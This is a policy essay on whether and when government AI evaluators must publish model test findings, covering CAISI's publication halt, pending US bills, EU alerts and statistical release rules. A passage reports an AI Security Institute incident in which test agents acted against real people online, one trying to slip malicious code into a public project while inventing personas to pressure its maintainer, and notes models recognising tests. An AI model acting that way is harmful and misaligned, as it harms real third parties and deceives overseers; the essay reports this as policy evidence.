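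This is a cyber finding about a powerful model, the kind of result that would stay secret under the security argument, so officials can publish such results when they want to. They treat American models differently. In May, CAISI published cyber scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by name, but the July document gives only group averages for American models. It reports that two publicly available models completed the simulated attack in six and seven attempts out of ten, without naming either. It also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but it has no similar finding for the American models because the evaluators tested those with the safeguards switched off.

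Favoritism is not the only possible explanation. Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K3 to the public and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it, by July 27, so early findings could help defenders prepare. American developers hand over unreleased models under agreements that may promise confidentiality. The classified framework also exempted models with public weights at first, according to the Center for AI Safety, so Kimi K3 may have fallen outside it. In August the White House was reportedly planning to include the most capable of these models, which could keep future findings on Chinese models from being published too.

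Even so, CAISI did treat Chinese and American models differently, and had done so before the halt. All three of its evaluations in the table were about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The halt ended the naming of American models in CAISI's cyber comparisons, at least in this instance, but CAISI had never made a practice of publishing adverse findings about them. Its evaluations of Chinese models had also become narrower. The first DeepSeek report found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones did. The May report covered five areas, none of them censorship, and the July report covered only cyber. The Action Plan had specifically called for censorship findings, so security can't easily explain their absence.

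### The letters

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the administration. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent the first of the three main letters on June 26 to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He accepted the security case and praised the NSA's expertise, but he argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The letter asked only that officials allow publication "to the extent possible", and it set no deadline and asked no questions that needed an answer. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was firmer. Four weeks after the letter, CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment, the kind of report Budd had praised, but no source connects it to his letter.

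Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote to White House officials around the start of August, just after the order's 60-day deadline passed. They asked how the government assesses advanced models and what its policy is on limiting access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote the most pointed of the three letters, dated August 13. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of CAISI's leaders, the deletion of the web page and the block on publishing, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He asked for answers by September 1, but his party was in the minority, so he couldn't compel a reply on his own. None of the three letters appears to have produced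 a public answer or a change of policy.

Khanna's letter also caused some confusion about Fall, who left CAISI in July after three months. Khanna wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned, but in his first question he wrote that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. One article he cited for that question, Transformer's, describes only Burns's removal and treats Fall as still in charge. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither Fall nor the department seems to have given a reason, and he could have resigned under pressure, but there is little evidence that he was forced out.

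### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the secret testing framework, and by early September it had sued several federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House science office quickly released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. About all he could learn from them was that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

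The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, expected to agree on a schedule for the remaining records, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office later sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents about the framework despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same office had helped to silence CAISI, which the framework replaced.

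Even a complete victory in the lawsuit wouldn't have produced a finding about what a model can do, because the suit concerned the rules for testing models. Getting the results would have required a separate request, which exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would probably have blocked.

### Where the halt stands

ABC News carried an Associated Press report on November 8 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the administration doesn't appear to have reversed the halt since. The only known exception to the halt is the Kimi K3 assessment, which the evaluators updated on August 12.

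The same report said CAISI had moved even closer to the White House. Two former government officials said anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

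The halt was almost certain to be noticed, but that didn't deter officials. Reporters exposed it within a week of the order, legislators from both parties objected, and a nonprofit went to court. Six months later the reports are still missing. The political backlash evidently wasn't enough to change the officials' decision, partly because no law obliged CAISI to publish anything. Budd could only make a request, Khanna had set his deadline himself, and Protect Democracy had no overdue finding to sue for. The halt was also unusually easy to notice because it covered everything at once. If officials had held back only one report on one American model, outsiders would have had no list of tests to show them it was missing.

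## Deciding which findings must be reported, and when

A legislature that wants CAISI's missing reports to count as overdue has to choose which event starts the reporting period, and whoever controls that event will largely control whether and when a report is due. Suppose CAISI starts testing a new model's biology skills on March 1, and its staff sign an adverse finding on April 5. The commerce secretary restricts the model on April 25, and the department's annual report is due on December 31.

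| The duty starts with | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A test | March 1 | The conclusion, which nobody has reached yet, and any subject the evaluator never tests |
| A finding | April 5 | Tests that officials cancel and conclusions that stay in draft |
| A government order | April 25 | Every finding that the government ignores |
| A calendar date | December 31 | Urgency, and individual findings if a summary is enough |

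A test register requires an entry whenever a test is run. Tests are hard to hide because the developer and the evaluating staff both know about them. But evaluators try out many prompts and tools before they settle on a design. Counting each trial as a test would make the register unreadable, while counting only formal tests would let officials leave out an embarrassing one by calling it exploratory.

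Readers need findings, but someone has to sign them, and an official can leave the April 5 report in draft for a year. A calendar date is the only reporting trigger that nobody can postpone, but a department can meet the deadline with a few pages of generalities.

Requiring a report only when officials issue an order is the easiest rule to administer, because orders are rare and the paperwork already exists. It is also the weakest protection against suppression, because outsiders learn only about the findings that officials chose to act on.

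The drafter also has to decide whether the duty covers every finding or only adverse ones. If it covers only adverse ones, a supervisor can remove the duty by softening "exceeds the threshold" to "approaches the threshold", and readers will assume the model passed. Covering every finding would not be a great burden, since CAISI's total was just over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

The length of the reporting period matters as much as when it starts. The government's early access under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days, so a report due within 30 days of a finding would often arrive after other organizations had the model.

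### What the bills in Congress would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved in June, would put CAISI into law. Under the bill, CAISI's director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". That is slightly better than the current situation, because a director who wanted to publish could cite a statute. But the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the bill puts no limit on dismissal.

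The bill's confidentiality clause is a larger obstacle. It bars the release of information that a developer has given CAISI unless the developer consents, and it exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests. It is unclear whether a test score is covered, because CAISI produces the score but does so using a model the developer provided. A cautious government lawyer would ask for consent, and a company has little reason to consent to the release of an adverse finding. The clause also forbids any government from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities, so officials might be unable to act on the finding either.

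The commerce secretary would also send two congressional committees an annual report on CAISI's budget, its staffing gaps, foreign competition and emerging AI capabilities that could affect national security. The secretary could satisfy the last item with a few general paragraphs about AI systems, without naming a model or listing a test. The House Science Committee voted 16 days after the press revealed the halt in CAISI's reports. The committee's summary of the session lists amendments on standards for AI agents, interpretability research and automated AI research, but none on publication.

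The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would make testing compulsory and fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would run classified tests and give developers a formal report on the results. It would also send Congress a plan for regulating AI within 360 days of enactment and update it at least every year. The plan must summarize the test results, but the department could report a dangerous ability without naming the model that has it. The bill has no provision for telling the public about the findings. Still, developers could no longer refuse further testing after a harsh finding without facing fines.

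Senator Mark Warner of Virginia also proposes compulsory access, but with even less reporting. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give an NSA center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency would then offer them voluntary security guidance. The testing clauses do not require findings to be published or sent to Congress. NIST would keep a registry in which developers could attest that they had submitted a model for testing. This would be only a partial test register, because it would not show whether the NSA ever ran the test.

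The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the strongest reporting clauses, though most of them apply to private findings. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the auditor would report to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it is late.

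The auditor also has a good reason to report problems in writing. It can lose its license if a model it has verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Government evaluators have no comparable incentive.

However, the auditor judges whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains, not whether the model crosses a danger threshold. An auditor could conclude that a model gives real help to people building weapons and still find the risk acceptable because the model is so useful.

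Under the FRONTIER Act, the government's reporting duties begin when the commerce secretary orders a model suspended or restricted because it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a present danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Within three days, the secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of the order and any technical assessment. The secretary doesn't have to prepare an assessment for a provisional order, or for any order issued before the secretary has published methods for judging such risks. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, so CAISI's own findings could remain unpublished.

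None of these bills appears to have become law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July 23 and had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One of them, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, was still pressing House leaders to act on AI in mid-September (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The two Senate bills don't seem to have left committee. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

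### A warning that stops with the secretary

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force. An auditor's regular report of January 4 found a developer's precautions adequate, and the developer published a redacted copy in early February. On March 1, after a model update, the auditor concludes that the model can shut down a regional power grid without human direction and that the danger is imminent. The secretary of commerce receives the warning and does nothing. If everyone else acts on the last permitted day, the news spreads as follows.

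| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The auditor reaches its conclusion | The auditor |
| March 4 | The auditor refers the matter to the secretary, within 72 hours | The secretary, and perhaps some state attorneys general |
| March 8 | The auditor files an urgent supplement, within seven days | The under secretary, the developer and perhaps some state attorneys general |
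| March 15 to 29 | The developer proposes remedies, the auditor gives an opinion on them, and the developer sends both to the under secretary | Nobody new |
| July 4 | The auditor files its next regular report | Nobody new |
| August 3 | The developer publishes a redacted copy | The public and Congress |

Congress would learn nothing officially for five months, because the three-day notice is required only when there is an order, and here there is none. The FRONTIER Act does not set a deadline for the secretary to answer a referral or require the secretary to give reasons for declining to act. The secretary must also report to the committees twice a year on the use of the emergency power, but a referral that led to no action arguably does not count as a use.

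The public has to wait because the 30-day publication clause covers only regular reports. Urgent supplements fall under a subsection with no publication requirement, and the bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests once the under secretary has them. The August version may not reveal much either, because the developer can black out passages to protect cybersecurity or public safety if it describes and justifies each redaction. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction, but the under secretary, who works for the secretary who ignored the warning, decides the dispute.

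An auditor could shorten the wait by filing an extra report on March 2, since the bill sets a minimum frequency for regular reports but no maximum. The developer would then have to publish it by April 1, unless later regulations prevented this.

State attorneys general are the most likely outsiders to find out early. They may opt in to receive regular reports, urgent supplements and "referrals pursuant to subsection (p)". That seems to include the 72-hour referral, which is in subsection (p). But the clause that creates this referral names only the secretary as recipient, and a nearby clause deals separately with referrals of legal violations to state attorneys general. If the opt-in covers only referrals of legal violations, they would still receive the urgent supplement, which must state whether the risk is imminent.

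Either way, they may opt in only under regulations that the under secretary "may" issue, so a reluctant department could keep them out by issuing none. The bill also sets no deadline for passing these documents on, and it doesn't settle whether a state attorney general may make them public. Those who receive the warning can sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules, but they can't enforce or demand an emergency order.

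Under the bill, only an emergency order from the secretary can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary did not issue one, no one else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict the model on those grounds.

If the secretary had issued a provisional order on March 5, the four committees would have received it by March 8. The public might have had to wait until mid-April, because the bill requires publication only of final orders and a provisional order can last 45 days. A secretary who is worried about exposure therefore has a reason to do nothing, since issuing an order brings congressional scrutiny within three days, while ignoring the auditor brings none until August.

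### What would happen to state disclosure laws

State law might otherwise provide a second way for findings to reach the public. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026.

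The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The disclosure category expressly includes the results, methods and thresholds of tests. The word "new" could be read to mean that existing laws would survive, but the ban on enforcing laws, not just adopting them, suggests that they would not. A state could no longer require the developer in the example to publish the March finding sooner than the federal timetable requires.

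The bill descends from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no such limit. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but argued against passing it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. Removing the time limit strengthens the case for narrower pre-emption.

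The case for a single national rule is reasonable, because a developer that has to describe one incident to several states, in different formats and on different dates, may write shorter and more guarded reports. But that argument holds only if the federal channel works, and in the example the channel fails for five months.

The bill leaves states free to set rules for their own purchase and use of AI, so a state could probably refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed its test results. A law requiring a state agency to publish its own findings would also seem to survive, because it binds the agency and not the developer. But the agency would have to test models it could already use, since the bill would prevent the state from demanding special access.

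### Alerts in the EU and audits under the White House accord

The EU starts the process earlier, with a suspicion. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs only reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

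This has two advantages over the American bills. The experts can speak up before they finish a test, and they don't work for the officials who will receive the alert. But the panel has no duty to send an alert. If it does send one, the Commission may investigate, but must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the Commission doesn't investigate, Article 90 doesn't require it to tell the Board about the alert, and it doesn't require publication in either case. An ignored alert could therefore go undisclosed, much like an ignored referral to the commerce secretary.

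In the United States, the executive branch has also arranged audits without waiting for Congress. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

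The audits don't appear to come with any requirement to publish. The announced dates are for hiring auditors and for the standards, and a voluntary accord can't create a legal duty. The standards could still include a provision for publication. Without one, companies could release only the favorable audits.

### Wording for a duty that starts with a finding

The FRONTIER Act's gap would be easy to narrow. Congress could extend the 30-day publication clause to urgent supplements and require auditors to copy each 72-hour referral to the four committees. A duty on a government evaluator needs fuller wording, for example:

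1. A finding exists when a member of the evaluating staff signs a written conclusion about what a model can do. If nobody has signed one 30 days after the last run of a test, the scores and the staff's latest draft count as the finding.
2. The Director shall send each finding, as the staff signed or drafted it, to the House and Senate commerce committees within 30 days. If the finding places a model above a danger threshold, the limit is three days.
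3. The Director shall publish each finding within 30 days. The Director may remove only details that would help someone cause serious harm or that reveal a trade secret, and shall mark and explain each removal.
4. These duties apply whether or not any official accepts the finding or acts on it.
5. If a finding places a model above a danger threshold and the Secretary has not restricted the model within 14 days of receiving it, the Secretary shall give the committees written reasons.
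6. No agreement with a developer may limit these duties.

Under this wording, if government staff had signed the power-grid finding on March 1, the committees would have had it by March 4. The secretary would have had to give them an explanation about two weeks later, and the public would have had a redacted version by March 31.

An evaluator could still put off the deadline in clause 1 by running one more prompt every few weeks, so that the test never ends. A limit counted from the first run, say 90 days, would prevent that, but only if someone records when each test begins. Counting drafts as findings may also discourage staff from writing drafts.

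The three-day limit gives supervisors a reason to keep a finding just below the threshold, where the slower deadline applies and the secretary does not have to give an explanation. The law would also have to require written thresholds, because no finding can exceed a threshold the government has never written down. Three days is also little time to catch a scoring error, and a careful scientist may delay signing for fear of raising a false alarm. Signing on time would be easier if the evaluator could correct a finding later and the correction went to the same recipients.

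As long as testing is voluntary, the evaluator could lose its access because of clause 6. Hawley's compulsory testing would solve this. A legislature unwilling to make testing compulsory could instead let the Director withhold the public version until the model launches, while the committees still received theirs on time. Clause 3's exception for dangerous details could also be abused, and unless the law dealt with classification separately, a department could avoid the clause entirely by classifying the finding.

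Reporting deadlines are harder to enforce against a government department than against a company. A fine of $1 million a day hurts a developer, but fining a department only moves money from one part of the government to another. A more useful remedy would let outsiders ask a court to order the release of an overdue finding. If the statute set a fixed date, the judge would only have to decide whether it had passed and whether the redactions were allowed. The lawsuit might still take months, and a model can be on sale for most of that time.

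## Publishing findings on a fixed schedule

Government statisticians already publish on fixed dates, as a reporting duty for AI evaluators would require. They announce the dates months ahead, before anyone knows whether the figures will embarrass a president or prime minister.

### The release calendar for US statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates every month how many jobs employers have added or cut. In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described some of the bureau's unemployment figures when they came out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, later recalled that it responded with a directive on how agencies should release important economic figures.

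OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) tightened those rules. The last report of each year must give the date and time of every report due the following year. Agencies should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. They may change a release date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and they must announce and fully explain the change. They must also announce any planned change of method at least three reports ahead, so an official who dislikes a figure can't switch that month to a method that produces a more favorable one.

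The directive also limits early access. The president gets the figures as soon as they are ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Reporters and others who receive them under embargo get them at most 30 minutes before release. The 1985 text barred everyone in the executive branch except the statisticians from commenting for an hour after release, so that the statisticians' account came first. OMB revised the timing of those comments in 2024, according to Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 15, 2024* (2024). The Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, already applies the directive to its own statistics.

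This protection is formally weak because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, OMB can grant exceptions, and OMB answers to the president. An agency that misses a date has to explain why but faces no penalty. The calendar works largely because so many investors, employers and journalists expect the figures at a known minute.

### How Britain ended ministers' early access

Britain also tried limiting early access, then abandoned that approach. The executive director of the Royal Statistical Society wrote in The Conversation that, in 2017, 114 people could see one day's labor market figures before the public did. John Pullinger, the National Statistician and head of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), had warned in December 2016 that access was growing and damaging trust. On March 1, 2017, he cut the number of people with access and the time they had.

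By June, Pullinger had decided that the cuts weren't working. In *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017* (Pullinger, 2017), he concluded that early access harmed public trust more than it helped, and he ended it from July 1. Norgrove, the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, agreed. He wrote in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* (Norgrove, 2017) that the authority did not believe ministers and officials should see statistics before Parliament and the public. ONS still allows exceptions but publishes each one.

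The ban covered only the ONS. Departments that produced their own statistics could still show them to ministers before publication. Because the AI Security Institute is part of a department, a British drafter who followed usual departmental practice would let the minister see its findings first.

ONS also reconsidered its release dates. Its labor market figures had been coming out on the day of Prime Minister's Questions, when members of Parliament question the prime minister, and members risked debating numbers they hadn't had time to understand. An evaluator that could pick its own release day might choose the evening before a public holiday, when its findings would probably get less attention.

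### A weak jobs report and a dismissed commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that US employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The June figure fell from 147,000 to 14,000. The cut was unusually large, but revisions are routine, and Axios' *Amid Trump orders to fire BLS commissioner* (2025) called this one "both normal and expected of the agency".

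Within hours, President Trump announced that he was firing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the report was "rigged" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). Her career deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting head. Commissioners typically serve four-year terms, but a president can fire them, according to *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data after dismal employment report*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Value the Markets.

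The bureau kept publishing bad news. A year later, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that there had been no evidence of manipulation and that the BLS had announced job losses in several months. The report for July 2026 showed a loss of 23,000 jobs (Brown, 2026, *Trump's Jobs Promise Meets the Numbers, and the Numbers Are Brutal*) and the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer losing her job. The bureau released it hours before the Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, by 51 to 47. Another weak report came out on December 4, 2026 (Ewall-Wice, 2026, *Trump Humiliated With Bombshell Hours After Bragging Over Jobs Market*).

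The schedule failed once, when a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 stopped the bureau from collecting data. The bureau published no unemployment rate for one month, the first such gap in its history, and no monthly inflation rates for October and November. Everyone could see which figures were missing and why, and in May 2026 the bureau held open meetings on how to deal with the gaps.

Publication on a fixed date protected the July 2025 figures. The directive entitled the president to see them before the public did, but the bureau released them on schedule, and he could only attack them afterwards. The fixed date did not protect McEntarfer, and may have made her easier to blame, since she was the public face of an unwelcome report.

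The effect on the bureau's independence is harder to judge. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. Matsumoto is a career economist who promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. But Mutikani reported that more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The administration also plans to strip job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and a former commissioner feared that statisticians would be among them. Mass layoffs and poor funding probably caused more of the vacancies than the dismissal did.

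A fixed publication schedule would probably protect an AI evaluator less than it protected the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS jobs report comes out every month and uses much the same method, so a commissioner who distorted it under pressure would risk leaving a visible break in the series. Tests of AI models change with each generation of models, so if a new director softened the wording of the next finding, outsiders would have no earlier finding on the same model to compare it with.

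### Dates, signatures and redactions

AI models aren't released on a regular schedule, so the law has to set publication days without knowing which findings will be ready. Suppose it names the first and third Tuesdays of each month, and requires the evaluator to publish on those days every finding that its staff signed at least ten days earlier. A finding signed nine days before a publication day would wait for the next one, at most three weeks later, so the longest wait is 30 days. A finding signed on April 5, 2027, would be published on April 20.

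If no finding is due, the director should have to sign a statement saying so. Otherwise, an official can suppress a finding by doing nothing. A signed false statement is much more to ask of a colleague and much easier to punish.

The people who ran the test should sign the finding, and the law should allow its release without the director's signature. A director who disagrees could add a note. Several signatures would help, since an official who wanted revenge couldn't get it by dismissing one person. But signing exposes staff, and some may prefer that the published version list their job titles, with their names on file elsewhere.

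AI findings differ from statistics most in the need for early access. A minister who learns that a model can disable hospital networks needs to act before the public reads the finding, perhaps by restricting the model or warning the hospitals, which isn't true of an unemployment rate. A complete ban on early access, like the one at the ONS, would therefore be a mistake.

The law could instead let officials in named posts read a finding, but not edit it, as soon as staff sign it. They could comment only in writing, and the evaluator would publish their comments and a list of who received the text and when. Pullinger's experience is a reason to name the posts in the statute, because a vaguer test, such as "those who need to know", tends to admit more people every year. The developer should also get a few days to point out factual errors and trade secrets.

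Redaction should be limited to harmful details, trade secrets and test questions that are still in use. The subject, threshold and result should never be redacted, and each redaction should be marked to show its length.

Neither the department nor the developer should make the final decision on a redaction, since either may care more about hiding an embarrassing finding than about protecting sensitive details. A small panel outside the department, whose members have security clearances and technical training, could settle disputes within ten days. Meanwhile the evaluator would publish the undisputed findings, so a dispute over one paragraph couldn't delay the rest. Much depends on who appoints the panel. If the president can replace all its members at will, it offers little more protection than the department would.

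The OMB directive relies on embarrassment to deter missed dates. That suits a report the whole financial world is expecting, but few people would notice a missing finding on a model they had never heard of. The law could instead require staff, when they sign a finding, to deposit a short summary with an office outside the department, which would publish it on the due date unless the panel had ordered a change. In the United States, the Government Publishing Office could do this, since it belongs to Congress, although an administration might challenge the arrangement in court.

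Automatic release could make sensitive findings public too early. Revell (2026) reports in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* that the BLS released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024, and that an inspector general found in 2026 that it still needed more safeguards. A premature report on how to build a pathogen could do far more harm than a premature jobs figure, which can make some traders rich, so evaluators should release only the summary automatically.

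### What the UK institute publishes by choice

The AI Security Institute has no duty to publish, but it publishes a good deal, often naming the company and the model. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the institute's evaluation of that Anthropic model, which had a 73% success rate on expert hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

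In July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the open internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

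The institute also described its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had set up some tasks incorrectly. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and on October 1 the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained how it had changed them before resuming.

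The AI Security Institute published a fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on October 23. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulated copies of the original. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

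These publications are good evidence that a government evaluator can publish serious criticism of a leading company's model without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence about whether evaluators suppress findings. The institute had already told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and had worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, so staying silent would have been risky. In its account, the institute also didn't place the model above a danger threshold or call for a halt to its release. Nobody outside the government knows whether the institute has withheld other findings.

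### Whether a foreign developer makes publishing easier

Britain has little commercial reason to hide findings about Anthropic or OpenAI, just as CAISI had little reason to hide its findings on Chinese models. Google DeepMind would be a harder test for Britain because, although it belongs to an American company, its headquarters are in London and the AI Security Institute has expanded a research partnership with it.

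A foreign developer's government can also affect the institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't link the request to the institute's publications, but it showed how quickly the institute could lose access.

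The institute published its October account less than two weeks after access returned, when it had an obvious reason to avoid offending anyone in Washington. A fixed schedule would make such timing easier to defend, because a minister could tell an angry ally or company that the statute required publication on that date.

### The case against release

Opponents of public release have four serious objections: a finding can teach misuse, expose the tests, reveal trade secrets and drive companies out of voluntary testing. A summary that gives the threshold result without the method answers much of this. For the biology test above, it might read:

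- Model: the developer's name for it, tested March 1 to April 2, 2027, with safeguards off
- Threshold: enables a person with a basic science degree to produce a known pathogen
- Result: above the threshold
- Signed: three members of the evaluating staff, April 5
- Removed: 41 pages of method and transcripts, because they could help someone cause serious harm

Nobody could make a pathogen from those five lines or attack a company with the institute's published scores for Mythos Preview, but criminals can still learn from the summary which model is worth stealing or tricking. If the developer hasn't released the model, few of them can reach it. If it is already on sale, customers and defenders need the warning as much as attackers want it. The worst case is a model whose weights anyone can download, because no government can recall it. The evaluator then has to publish before the weights come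 out, as it just managed to do with Kimi K3, or accept that its warning will also show attackers which dangerous model to download.

Publishing a test's method can spoil the test. Developers might train their models on the questions, and a model that has learned to recognize a test may behave better in it than in real use. Souly et al. (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setting that the models they tried couldn't reliably tell apart from real use, and they discuss models recognizing tests as a limitation. They still published the method, presumably so that other researchers could check and improve it.

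Publishing only a summary keeps the method secret, but readers can't check whether the test was sound or whether a supervisor changed the full report afterwards. To make tampering detectable, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the same day as the summary. This is a short code computed from the text, which would no longer match if anyone altered a word. It reveals nothing about the contents. Once the evaluator retires the test and releases the full report, including the method, anyone could use the code to confirm that the text is the original.

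A model that falls just short of a threshold gets the same "below" result as a harmless one, so the summary should also state how close the model came. Readers also can't interpret the result if the threshold is secret, as it may be under the classified process in Executive Order 14409.

The trade secrets objection is the easiest to answer, because a finding of "above the threshold" doesn't reveal how the developer built the model. But the existence of an unreleased model may be a real secret. Publishing only at launch would protect it, but a company might use a powerful model internally for a year and never launch it. The institute's incident report warned that capable agents could cause harm in this kind of internal setting. The law should therefore set a publication deadline, perhaps 90 days after the finding, whether or not the model has launched.

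The summary does least to stop companies from withdrawing, because a company worried about lost sales fears the words "above the threshold", and the summary contains little else. The British evidence is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic responded to criticism with its own analysis instead of leaving. That analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on the same day as the institute's account and dealt with the same behavior.

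But Anthropic was dealing with the AI Security Institute, which could choose its words and timing, and a company might trust a partner's discretion more than a statute that allows none. Britain also isn't about to remove companies' option to leave. In October 2026 the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

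Where testing is voluntary, the evaluator could at least publish the names of developers that refuse a test or stop cooperating. A company would have to weigh the harm from a bad finding against the suspicion that follows a refusal. This would put real pressure on a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but much less on one that sells mainly to people who don't read such lists.

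## Reporting directly to a legislature

Legislators can receive findings that are too dangerous to publish, but many reports reach them only through officials who may have reasons to change the text. In the United States, an agency's draft usually goes to the head of the department and then to OMB, the president's budget office, which checks anything that comments on legislation against the president's policy. In Britain, ministers control what their departments tell Parliament. With a direct report, the evaluator sends legislators its own text, which its superiors can object to but can't hold back.

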